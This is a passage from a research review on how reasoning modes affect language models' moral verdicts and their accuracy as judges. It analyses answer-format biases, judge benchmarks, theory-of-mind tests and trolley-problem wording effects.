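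Repeating the same question many times gives a precise estimate of how the model answers that wording, but it misses the larger variation between wordings. Huang asked for moral ratings in 24 equivalent forms, and for the typical configuration, about 90% of the variation between forms came from the wording and only 10% from randomness between repeats.

### Separating a moral stance from a habit of answering

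The 24 forms are part of Huang's much larger experiment on how much a question's wording and layout determine a model's moral verdict. Its 20 dilemmas involve sacrificing someone for the greater good, failing to act, redistributing wealth and assisted dying. In each, one option follows from weighing harms and benefits and the other from keeping to a moral rule. Between late June and late August 2026, Huang made 1,353,104 calls, putting the dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at various reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. The main analysis leaves out the two veterinary dilemmas.

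The basic step is to ask "Do you approve?" and, separately, "Do you oppose?" about the cost–benefit option. Let p₁ be the share of answers to the first question that support the option, which means "yes", and p₂ the share of answers to the second that support it, which means "no". Then

stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1 and bias = p₁ − p₂.

A model that always supports the option has a stance of 1 and a bias of 0. A model that says "no" to everything has p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, so its stance is 0 and its bias is −1. This second model would seem to reject the option if asked only the first question, and to support it if asked only the second.

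That model might be drawn to the word "no", or to whichever option comes last in "Answer only with yes or no". Asking again with "no or yes" separates the two. A pull towards the word stays the same when the order changes, while a pull towards a position reverses:

- bias with "yes" first = word + position
- bias with "no" first = word − position

Half the sum of the two biases is the word effect, and half the difference is the position effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in instant mode had a bias of −0.91 with "yes" first. The published components imply a bias of about −0.48 with "no" first. The word effect is therefore (−0.91 − 0.48)/2, or −0.70, and the position effect is (−0.91 + 0.48)/2, or −0.21. In plainer terms, the model said "no" to about 95% of the questions when "no" came last and about 74% when it came first, although half of them asked whether it approved and half whether it opposed.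 (The exact sizes are uncertain, because only 43% of the planned sets of answers for this model were fully readable.)

### GPT-5.6-Luna and the pull to affirm

Changing the order cannot separate the word "yes" from affirming, because the two always go together in these questions. So Huang also replaced the words with letters. In half of these questions A stood for yes and B for no, and in the other half the reverse. Two verbs, two orders and two assignments of letters make eight versions of each question.

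Let Y be +1 if the model affirms and −1 if it denies. Let V be +1 for "approve" and −1 for "oppose", L be +1 when A stands for yes and −1 when B does, and O be +1 when yes comes first and −1 when it comes second. Leaving out interactions, the average answer to each version is

Y = a + sV + lL + oO.

Across the eight versions, V, L and O each average zero, so the average of Y is a, the pull to affirm whatever the question asks. Multiplying Y by V before averaging gives s, the stance, because V² is always 1 and the other terms cancel. Multiplying by L instead gives l, the pull towards the letter A, and multiplying by O gives the pull towards the first option. A model that always picked A would affirm in four versions and deny in four, so l would be 1 and the other three values would be zero.

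GPT-5.6-Luna in instant mode looked nearly unbiased on the ordinary questions, with a bias of −0.08. In the lettered version, its bias toward affirming was +0.42, the largest of any configuration, meaning it affirmed about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a consistent model. The bias also appeared with other labels and at other reasoning settings, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42.

The pull could exist in the ordinary questions too only if an opposite pull towards the word "no" cancelled it almost exactly. Alternatively, turning a verdict into an arbitrary letter may create the pull. Huang also found that the pull depends heavily on the wording. When the second question asked about the opposite course of action, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", the pull shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the margins of error included zero. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna's response to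 one kind of question and may not reflect a general tendency to agree.

### Does reasoning remove the biases or move them?

The table compares instant mode with the highest reasoning setting Huang used for each model. The first three columns of results come from ordinary yes/no questions and the last from questions with letters. The components do not always add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model (median reasoning tokens when on) | Total bias, "yes" first | Word | Position | Pull to affirm |
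|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (639) | −0.74 → −0.42 | −0.40 → −0.28 | −0.33 → −0.15 | +0.03 → −0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (476) | −0.91 → −0.22 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 | +0.04 → −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (656) | −0.27 → −0.13 | −0.15 → −0.11 | −0.13 → −0.02 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 (191) | −0.32 → −0.04 | −0.23 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 | +0.05 → −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 (161) | +0.01 → −0.04 | +0.03 → −0.04 | −0.02 → 0.00 | +0.10 → +0.03 |
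| GPT-5.4-mini (229) | +0.01 → +0.11 | +0.01 → +0.10 | +0.01 → +0.01 | +0.22 → +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (65) | −0.08 → −0.09 | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.08 | +0.42 → +0.22 |

The Claude models had the largest biases on ordinary questions, and reasoning removed much of them. Huang's conclusion that reasoning reshapes the biases without repairing them understates this improvement, but it fits the GPT models better. Luna's tendency to affirm fell by half while its total bias on ordinary questions hardly changed, and GPT-5.4-mini's total bias was higher at the low reasoning setting (+0.19) than with no reasoning or at the high setting.

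The figures for Sonnet 4.6 in thinking mode use a looser parsing rule that recovers answers the strict rule missed. Under the strict rule, the reduction in the model's total bias was too small to distinguish from zero, so the choice of parsing rule alone could have changed the conclusion. The model may also have changed between tests. Huang tested the highest setting about two weeks after the others, and a related measure of the model's order effect in instant mode fell by about half in seven weeks, with no change in the model's name.

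Reducing a model's bias toward one answer can lower its measured accuracy. Suppose the reference label is "no" for 70% of the items in a benchmark. A model that always answers "no" scores 70%. If reasoning removes this bias and the model then answers 65% of the "yes" items and 65% of the "no" items correctly, its score falls to 65%. On a benchmark where 70% of the labels were "yes", the same change would raise its score from 30% to 65%. If a study asks each question in only one form, researchers can't distinguish a change in this bias from a change in judgment.

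Reasoning can also reduce the average bias without making the model less biased on close calls. To examine this, Huang used the ratings to place each dilemma on a scale θ from −1 to +1, where positive values favour the cost–benefit option. Ratings of 0.7 for that option and 0.3 for the alternative give θ = 0.4. The probability of supporting the option is then modelled as

p = σ((θ ± m)/s),

where σ turns any number into a probability, m is the strength of the pull, and s is small when the model is decisive. The plus sign applies when "yes" supports the option and the minus sign when "no" does.

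For Claude Haiku 4.5, m for the word effect changed from −0.416 in instant mode to −0.170 in thinking mode, and s from 0.375 to 0.140. On a dilemma with θ = 0.5, the formula gives a bias of −0.36 in instant mode and −0.08 in thinking mode. On an even dilemma, with θ = 0, it gives −0.50 and −0.54. So reasoning made the model more decisive, and the word effect showed less on clear dilemmas but stayed about as strong on the closest ones. The thinking-mode fit is less reliable because many of the answers hardly varied. For the position effect, both fits are more reliable, and the bias on even dilemmas fell by about half with reasoning.

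The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote no reasoning tokens in 99% of calls at low effort, the only reasoning setting with full results.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

An experimenter can drop the answer code if it causes trouble. Huang also asked most of the configurations to say in their own words what they would do. A second model then recorded whether each answer chose the cost–benefit option, the rule or neither, and a model from another company repeated this step as a check.

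Both transcribers gave the same definite verdict on 97.5% of the 23,035 answers. All 159 disagreements were about whether the answer had made a choice, not which choice it had made. Swapping the order of the options or changing the transcriber's labels did not reverse any verdict. Across dilemmas, the transcribed choices correlated strongly with both the ratings and the balanced yes/no answers (median 0.87 for each).

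These correlations show that the methods rank the dilemmas similarly, but one method could still consistently favour the cost–benefit option more than another. The high rate of definite answers is also partly due to the prompts, at least one of which told the model that it had to decide and name a single course of action. With a freer prompt, the model might hedge more often. The human check was small and used deliberately difficult cases. In 120 of them, Huang's reading matched one transcriber's in 88% of cases and the other's in 78%, and nearly all the disagreements were about whether the model had committed to an answer.

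Transcription is also easier than most grading, because the second model only has to find a decision already in the text. Human and model graders agreed only modestly in the study by Kierans and colleagues, which suggests that a model may be less accurate when it must decide whether two moral arguments match.

### Gaps that a better format leaves unexplained

Parsing cannot explain a change in score if the parser reads every answer both with and without reasoning. In the study by Laddha and colleagues, the parser read nearly every answer in both conditions for Phi-4, a small judge that lost accuracy with reasoning. A bias towards one answer might still explain that loss.

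Huang's ratings provide a stronger test, because they avoid yes/no answers, balance the direction of the scale and the option the model rates, and were almost always readable. If reasoning affected only how models give their answers, the average ratings should barely change. For the Claude models, they changed by 0.04 or less between instant mode and the highest reasoning setting. For the GPT models, they moved towards the cost–benefit option, by 0.10 for GPT-5.5 and about 0.19 for both GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-Luna. Some shifts on individual dilemmas were large, such as GPT-5.4-mini's move from −0.28 to +0.66 on one about medicine. The study has no reference labels, so it can't show whether these shifts bring the models closer to what people think.

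## Task difficulty, model size and unmatched models

Reasoning might help only when a judgment contains something to check, such as a calculation, and otherwise just use more compute or introduce errors. Results from model judges mostly fit this idea, with some clear exceptions. Model size explains less. Small models are worse judges with or without reasoning, but there is little good evidence that making a model larger changes reasoning from harmful to helpful.

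### Judgments with something to check

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models as judges, with thinking on and off. For each question, the judge chose between two responses, and a choice counted as correct if it matched the benchmark's label. Half of the 620 pairs in the JudgeBench benchmark test college-level knowledge, and the rest cover mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. RewardBench adds ordinary chat and safety (such as whether a chatbot should refuse a request), and RewardBench 2 adds factual accuracy and following instructions exactly.

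Thinking improved accuracy most in mathematics and programming. The gains were small for safety and knowledge, and in some cases accuracy fell. The overall figures don't show these differences.

| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain | Tokens used, compared with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | +8.3 | about 19 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | +4.5 | about 6 times |
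| Qwen3-8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | +5.7 | about 6 times |

The prompt required an explanation before the verdict in both modes, but with thinking off it required only a short one, so the comparison is between long and short reasoning.

Three of the study's examples show how the effect of thinking varies. In a mathematics problem, one response missed a factor of 7. With thinking off, the judge preferred that response for its detailed explanations. With thinking on, it redid the count and chose the other. On a question about why Mars looks red, one response blamed copper oxide instead of iron oxide, and the judge chose correctly in both modes. But on a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork, thinking led the judge to choose the worse response. It criticised the better one for, among other things, not fully explaining why one fork was better than another.

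Zhang and colleagues describe the third case as reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations. The judge may also have lacked the medical knowledge it needed. A model can redo a calculation using only the text in front of it, but writing more won't give it a fact it never learned. Moral questions may pose the same problem if the right answer depends on the norms of a particular group of raters.

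If reasoning did a lot of harm on recognisable kinds of items, a judge that reasoned selectively should clearly beat one that always reasoned. Zhang and colleagues built such a system, RACER, which uses a small network to decide whether to switch reasoning on for each item. They tested it on a pair of 8B models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. Accuracy was 67.3% without reasoning, 79.9% with reasoning on every item, and up to 80.9% with RACER. The gain over constant reasoning was at most one point, so either reasoning does little predictable harm on these items or the network can't predict where it does. RACER mainly saved tokens, using about 2.9 times as many as the ordinary model, compared with 4.1 times for constant reasoning. Asking the models themselves whether they needed to reason didn't help, because the Qwen3 judges answered yes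 more than 99% of the time.

None of these benchmarks tests judgments of whether an act is wrong. The closest category is safety, where the label depends on a policy about what a chatbot should do. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, thinking raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on RewardBench's safety items from 84.2% to 87.7%. Giving the model a written rubric instead, with thinking off, raised it to 95.3%. A rubric also helped the 1.7B model much more than thinking did, though it lowered the 0.6B model's score. The two larger models seem to have erred mainly because they lacked the standard, which reasoning couldn't supply. The study did not test the rubric and thinking together.

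### Grading summaries and translations

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models grade summaries and translations as people do. Each summary received separate grades for consistency with the source article, coherence, relevance and fluency. Consistency is the easiest of these to check, because the judge can compare each claim with the article.

DeepSeek-R1 was much better than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, at grading consistency but worse at grading the other three. The figures below are Kendall correlations with human grades, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

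| Quality graded | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.565 | 0.331 |
| Coherence | 0.381 | 0.462 |
| Relevance | 0.303 | 0.446 |
| Fluency | 0.157 | 0.356 |

The checking explanation predicts this, but the reasoning model was also better at grading consistency in only one of the other four pairs in the study. OpenAI's o3-mini did the opposite of R1. It was worse than GPT-4o-mini at grading consistency (about 0.24 against 0.43) and better at grading coherence and fluency.

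Changing o3-mini's reasoning effort gives a cleaner test, because the model stays the same. For translations, the model had to find errors and rate how serious each one was, which is a checking task. Going from low to high effort raised the correlation with human scores from 0.471 to 0.577 for English–German and from 0.491 to 0.568 for Chinese–English, but barely changed it for Hebrew–English. For summaries, where the model gave ratings, the average correlation stayed between 0.333 and 0.337 at all three effort levels.

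### Working out what other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. It is closer to moral judgment than mathematics is, because whether we blame someone often depends on what they knew or intended. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. HiToM asks about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, such as where one character thinks another believes an object is hidden. ToMATO uses conversations between role-playing characters, and ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, emotions and intentions.

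The table gives the reasoning model's accuracy minus the non-reasoning model's, in percentage points.

| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and GPT-4o | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| o3 and GPT-4o | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on and off | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on and off | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |

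The non-reasoning models scored higher than the reasoning models in every comparison on ToMATO and lower in every comparison on ToMBench. The HiToM results fit the checking explanation worst. HiToM's answers follow step by step from the story, so reasoning should help most there, but three of the five reasoning models did worse.

Truncation may have caused much of the HiToM loss. Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting. English text usually averages about four characters per token, so that limit is roughly 8,000 characters. R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, about where the limit would have cut them off.

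The researchers instead conclude that long reasoning makes the models' judgments worse. In one test, they ended Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, above the 55.8% it scored with thinking off. They tried several limits on the same benchmark, so the best result probably overstates the benefit slightly. We would also expect this improvement if many of the original answers were missing.

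Removing the multiple-choice options also raised reasoning models' scores on HiToM. R1 improved from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B with thinking off fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Gong and colleagues found traces in which the model looked for ways to justify the listed options instead of following the story. The same could happen on moral tests with fixed options. However, a model with no options to discuss may also write less and so be less likely to hit the token limit.

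The ToMATO losses are harder to explain this way. Even at its best token limit, Qwen3-32B scored 72.8% on ToMATO in thinking mode, no better than its 73.2% with thinking off. But most of the ToMATO gaps are small, and a gap of one or two points could easily be noise, since the study gives two different baseline scores for DeepSeek-V3 on HiToM, 69.4% and 66.5%.

### Long traces mark hard items

Gong and colleagues also found that HiToM errors were concentrated in long responses. Long responses were more common on questions with more levels of nesting, so difficulty could explain both the length and the errors, as with the moral questions in *MM-MoralBench*.

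*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) separated difficulty from length by setting the difficulty in advance. Davidson showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Some pairs were easy, such as a post with a racist slur next to one with no slur. Others were hard because both posts contained the same slur, so people had to consider details such as the topic or the replies. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs.

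People took about 31% longer when both posts had the same slur, and the models' traces were 51% to 306% longer. For individual decisions, trace length and human response time were only weakly correlated (0.15 to 0.19), partly because people's response times vary for many reasons unrelated to the posts. When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to 0.85 to 0.93.

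The models agreed with people least often on the pairs they reasoned about longest. On the fifth of pairs with the longest traces, each model chose the same post as the human participant 51% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the fifth with the shortest traces, agreement was 75% to 95%. Davidson cautions against reading this as evidence that long reasoning ruins judgment. The task had no correct answers, and only one person judged each pair, so two people might well have disagreed on close calls too. The models also had no instant mode in this experiment, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed with people more by answering immediately.

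Trace length can reflect things other than difficulty. In the translation tests by Larionov and colleagues, o3-mini wrote more when it gave a translation a low score, perhaps because there were more errors to describe. Its scores were slightly more accurate when its traces were longer.

### Small models as judges

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested three Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking on and off. The "hard chat" category contains pairs in which the worse response may look better at first glance.

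| Category | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

The gain from thinking, averaged over the four categories, was between 10 and 11 points at all three model sizes. Size mainly changed which items benefited. On ordinary chat, the smallest model gained 19 points, while the largest gained only one because it was already nearly perfect. On hard chat, the smallest gained two points and the largest gained 19. Thinking seems to help most with items slightly too hard for the model to judge immediately. Those items differ from model to model, so difficulty and size are hard to treat as separate explanations.

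The smallest model, 0.6B, was probably guessing with or without thinking, even where it scored below 50%. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first response would score exactly 50%. In thinking mode, the model also failed to give a readable verdict on 7% of hard chat items and 4% of safety items. If the study counted these as wrong, the model was right on about 50% of the readable items in both categories.

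The study also counted the verdicts that the 4B model got right only with thinking or only without it. On hard chat, thinking corrected 22.5% of verdicts and spoiled 4.0%. On safety, it corrected 6.2% and spoiled 2.7%, and on ordinary chat it corrected 2.7% and spoiled 1.8%. Some of these verdicts would probably have changed between two runs in the same mode. Thinking can evidently turn a right verdict into a wrong one, but for this judge it corrected more verdicts than it spoiled in every category.

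### What differs between two released models

A released reasoning model and a released chat model can differ in size, base model and training as well as in reasoning, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. On HiToM, o4-mini scores six points lower than GPT-4o, while o3 scores 14 points higher. The apparent effect of reasoning therefore changes by 20 points depending on which reasoning model is compared with GPT-4o, even though all three models come from the same company.

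Larionov and colleagues reduced the problem by pairing most of their reasoning models with ordinary models of the same size and family. The table shows how much higher or lower the reasoning model's correlation with human grades was than the ordinary model's. SummEval and Eval4NLP are two sets of graded summaries.

| Reasoning and ordinary model | SummEval average | Eval4NLP | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English |
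|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | −0.048 | −0.047 | −0.126 | +0.004 | −0.071 |
| R1-Llama-70B and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.060 | −0.068 | −0.169 | −0.055 | −0.071 |
| R1-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5 32B | −0.038 | −0.055 | −0.133 | −0.052 | −0.054 |
| R1-Llama-8B and Llama 3.1 8B | −0.054 | −0.120 | −0.166 | −0.010 | −0.011 |
| o3-mini (high effort) and GPT-4o-mini | −0.009 | +0.010 | +0.167 | −0.014 | +0.081 |

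In the four DeepSeek pairs, the reasoning model did worse in 19 of 20 comparisons, but the three smaller reasoning models are imitations of R1 and could have inherited any weakness in how R1 grades text. The OpenAI pair is the least well matched. Larionov and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o-mini was o3-mini's closest non-reasoning equivalent, but OpenAI has not published either model's size.

The gaps also depend on how the models are tested. When the task was to say which of two translation systems was better overall, instead of grading single passages, no DeepSeek pair differed by more than 2.4 percentage points, and two of the four reasoning models were slightly ahead.

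Even when the models compared have the same size and base model, the losses could come from the later training of R1 and its imitators rather than from writing a reasoning trace. Testing the same checkpoint with thinking switched on and off would rule that out, but Larionov and colleagues did not do this. They suggest the gap might be smaller in such a comparison because both modes share the same training.

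Even a well-matched pair of models can give opposite results on different tasks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, whose data included a lot of mathematics and code, R1-Llama-8B was 12.6 points more accurate as a judge than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In another study, the same reasoning model did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B at grading summaries and translations. The models' size and training were the same in both studies, so the reversal must come from the tasks or from how the researchers posed and scored them.

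### Whether size explains the gap

The best evidence that model size explains the gap comes from HiToM, where thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 7.7 points and raised Qwen3-32B's by 9.4, with each model's weights held fixed. But when Gong and colleagues stopped the 8B model's thinking early and made it answer, it scored 14.8 points higher than in its instant mode. The small model could benefit from reasoning, so its original loss probably came from long or unfinished traces. Ni and colleagues tested models from 8B to 671B and found that the smaller reasoning models predicted disagreement worse than R1 did, but those models also differed from R1 in training.

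The translation and summary study provides the strongest evidence against size as the cause, because the losses occurred at 8B, 32B and 70B and in the full R1. Larionov and colleagues conclude that imitating R1's reasoning works poorly at 8B, because that model's average on SummEval was about half of R1's. But between 70B and 8B, the SummEval average fell about as much for the ordinary Llama models (from 0.375 to 0.228) as for the reasoning ones (from 0.315 to 0.174), so the gap between the two kinds hardly changed. On Eval4NLP the gap widened from 0.068 to 0.120, so size can affect how much reasoning lowers scores.

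The evidence therefore suggests that model size changes how large the effect is and which items it appears on, but usually not its direction. The HiToM reversal is the best evidence against this view, and repeating the test with a token limit high enough for every trace to finish would show whether the reversal is real. The direction can also differ between small judges of similar size. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, reasoning lowered Phi-4's accuracy but raised that of others.

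Model size did not determine whether reasoning helped or hurt on moral questions either. Chakraborty and colleagues found that prompting models to reason improved performance from their smallest models to their largest. These gains are also evidence against the idea that reasoning helps only when there is something to check, unless applying a moral rule to the facts of a case counts as checking.

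## Reasoning may change the moral position, not the competence

A model can agree with people less often after reasoning without judging any worse. In Huang's experiment, three GPT models rated the cost–benefit option more favourably with reasoning on, while the Claude models' ratings hardly changed. If most raters reject that option, rating it more favourably lowers a model's score, even if the model understood every case and applied a defensible principle consistently.

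This explanation could excuse almost any low score, so it needs evidence that reasoning moves verdicts in a consistent moral direction.

### One dilemma, two ways to judge it

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. You could push a large stranger off a bridge onto the track, which would stop the trolley but kill the stranger.

In consequentialist reasoning, whether an act is right depends on its outcomes. Pushing is right because one death is better than five. The best-known version is utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest overall well-being. In deontological reasoning, an act must respect moral rules and duties. Pushing is wrong because it breaks the rule against killing an innocent person as a means of saving others.

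In the original trolley problem, you pull a lever that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one worker. Most people accept pulling the lever but reject pushing the stranger. Many deontologists agree, because the worker's death is a side effect of saving the five, not the means. A model's approval of the push is therefore better evidence of which theory it follows than its approval of the lever, which reveals little.

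The psychologist Joshua Greene's work gives a reason to expect that reasoning could shift a model's moral position. In his account, as summarised in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), emotionally striking harm triggers fast disapproval in line with deontology, while slower thought favours weighing costs and benefits. This may not apply to language models, because it isn't clear that their immediate answers resemble emotional reactions. However, discussion does seem to have a similar effect on them. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models were more utilitarian when they judged dilemmas in groups than when they judged alone, although in one breakdown of the dilemmas only one category showed a statistically clear increase.

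A change of position could lower a model's score even if its competence stayed the same. In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 cases, the two theories conflict in 30, and most raters side with the rule in all 30. In instant mode, a model agrees with most raters on 160 cases, including 24 of the 30. Thinking mode makes it favour outcomes, so it agrees with them on only six of the 30. Its score falls from 80% to 71%, although its answers to the other 170 cases are the same. A general loss of competence would lower the score on those 170 cases too.

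### The reasons that models give

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) looked for a shift in the reasons models give. They wrote 640 cases in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups vary in size, age, gender, social status and fitness.

A second model labelled the reasons in each answer, using a list of eight consequentialist reasons, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological ones, such as protecting the vulnerable or treating everyone equally. The balance of reasons is the consequentialist share minus the deontological share, so it runs from −1 to +1. A model whose reasons are 60% consequentialist scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

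The researchers paired each of six reasoning models with its closest non-reasoning counterpart. The last column shows how often a model saved the larger group, where 1 means always.

| Ordinary → reasoning model | Balance of reasons | Saves the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | −0.09 → 0.18 | 0.77 → 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking off → on | −0.04 → 0.13 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking off → on | −0.23 → −0.01 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
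| Llama 3.1 8B → R1-Llama-8B | −0.08 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → R1-Llama-70B | −0.12 → −0.09 | 0.74 → 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.94 → 0.96 |

The reasoning models gave more consequentialist reasons, by about 0.16 on average, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.041). But there are only six pairs, so this result depends heavily on a few large changes. Five of the six moved in the same direction, and at least five would do so about 22% of the time if each pair were equally likely to move either way.

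The two Qwen 3 pairs are the best evidence in the study because only they compare the same weights, and both moved towards consequentialism. The other pairs also differ in training, which may itself affect the balance between consequentialist and deontological reasons. When Samway and colleagues compared four ordinary models before and after training on preference data, the three larger ones gave more deontological reasons afterwards and the smallest gave fewer. Some of a chat model's deontological reasoning may therefore come from preference training.

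The prompt told the ordinary models to think step by step, so none of the pairs compares reasoning with no reasoning. The study separately tested having models decide first and explain afterwards. Across all models, reasoning before deciding made the stated reasons more deontological than explaining afterwards did (a balance of 0.05 against 0.23), but it also led models to save the larger group more often (0.79 against 0.64).

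The reasons and the choices moved in opposite directions, perhaps partly because of how the labels work. A model that saves five people because every life counts equally gets a deontological label, even though its choice also has the best outcome. The models that most often appealed to equality also tended to save the larger group. Counting reasons is therefore a poor way to tell which principle determines a model's choices.

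The reasons models state are also less stable than their verdicts. In Madur's comparison, thinking mode changed the models' named ethical theory in 9–19% of scenarios, more often than it changed their verdicts. But the named theory also varied in 4–22% of scenarios between repeated runs in the same mode.

Agreement on verdicts can also hide disagreement about reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the reasons that people and models chose for their ethical judgments. On questions about duties and excuses, human annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). Reasoning could change a model's moral position in ways that a score based on verdicts would not show.

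### Away from intuition, but towards which theory?

*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, a study presented at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, compared quick answers with explicitly reasoned ones on taboo acts, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI systems. Models without reasoning were closer to human intuitions, while those with reasoning tended to favour consequentialist or rule-based choices, sometimes at the expense of autonomy and privacy.

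This supports the idea that reasoning moves models away from intuition, but not that it makes them consequentialist. Rule-based choices are closer to deontology, so the common feature seems to be reliance on an explicit principle. The study's abstract gives the direction of the difference but not its size. It also describes the shifts as misaligned with human values, which assumes that people's intuitions are the right measure of their values.

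### The trolley problem in four wordings

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to the trolley and footbridge dilemmas than GPT-4o. They asked whether smarter models might become more utilitarian. In their prompt, they named each dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" (or the equivalent for pushing), and required a yes or no and the number of deaths.

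Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test in March 2026 on two ordinary models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini. With 1,000 requests per model for each dilemma, the reasoning models again said yes more often than GPT-4o. He then tried four wordings: the original, one that reversed "Yes or No", one that described the scene in full, and one that asked "Is it morally permissible?" instead of "Should I?" He made 100 requests for each combination of model, dilemma and wording.

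The table shows the percentage of answers that were yes, meaning that they endorsed sacrificing one person to save five.

| Dilemma and model | Original | Order reversed | Scene described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever: GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Lever: GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever: o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lever: o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
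| Push: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push: GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Push: o3-mini (reasoning) | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Push: o3 (reasoning) | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

With the original wording, 69% of GPT-4o's answers were refusals or gave no clear verdict, so its 14% does not mean that it usually opposed pulling the lever. Himmelreich attributes these responses to a reluctance to give advice, which disappeared when the wording changed. The new question might also be easier to answer yes to, because "permissible" is a weaker standard than "should". But that can't be the whole explanation, because describing the scene had the same effect.

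In the lever case, the apparent difference in moral position between GPT-4o and the reasoning models came from the prompt. The main difference was that the reasoning models gave steadier answers. GPT-4o-mini's high scores may partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes", since it did so even in a version that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

The footbridge results partly support the idea that reasoning shifts a model's moral position. When the prompt described the scene, the reasoning models endorsed pushing in 71% and 43% of answers, while the ordinary models never did. But o3's figure fell to 9% when the question was whether pushing is permissible, and on that question the ordinary GPT-4o-mini endorsed pushing more often than either reasoning model.

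The reasoning models also often refused to answer the footbridge dilemma. With the original wording, o3-mini refused 86% of the time, while o3 refused 55% of the time, answered no 40% of the time, and answered yes 5% of the time. If a benchmark's reference label is "no", o3 scores 40% when refusals count as errors and 89% (40 out of 45) when they are excluded.

Answers also varied with the test date, as they may have in Huang's tests. GPT-4o answered yes to the original lever question 30.3% of the time in Himmelreich's first test and 14% of the time nine days later, with the same model version and prompt. The models also differ in training, so even the footbridge gap may not come from reasoning.

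These answers may not deserve the label "utilitarian". Himmelreich cites research in which people who endorsed sacrificing someone tended to be more self-centred or antisocial, which is hard to reconcile with impartial concern for everyone's good.

### Blame and the allocation of a kidney

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, provide better evidence about reasoning because they tested seven models with thinking both on and off. In the test case, two patients need the same kidney and differ only in that Patient B has a harmful habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. The human answers come from an earlier study by Chan and colleagues (2024).

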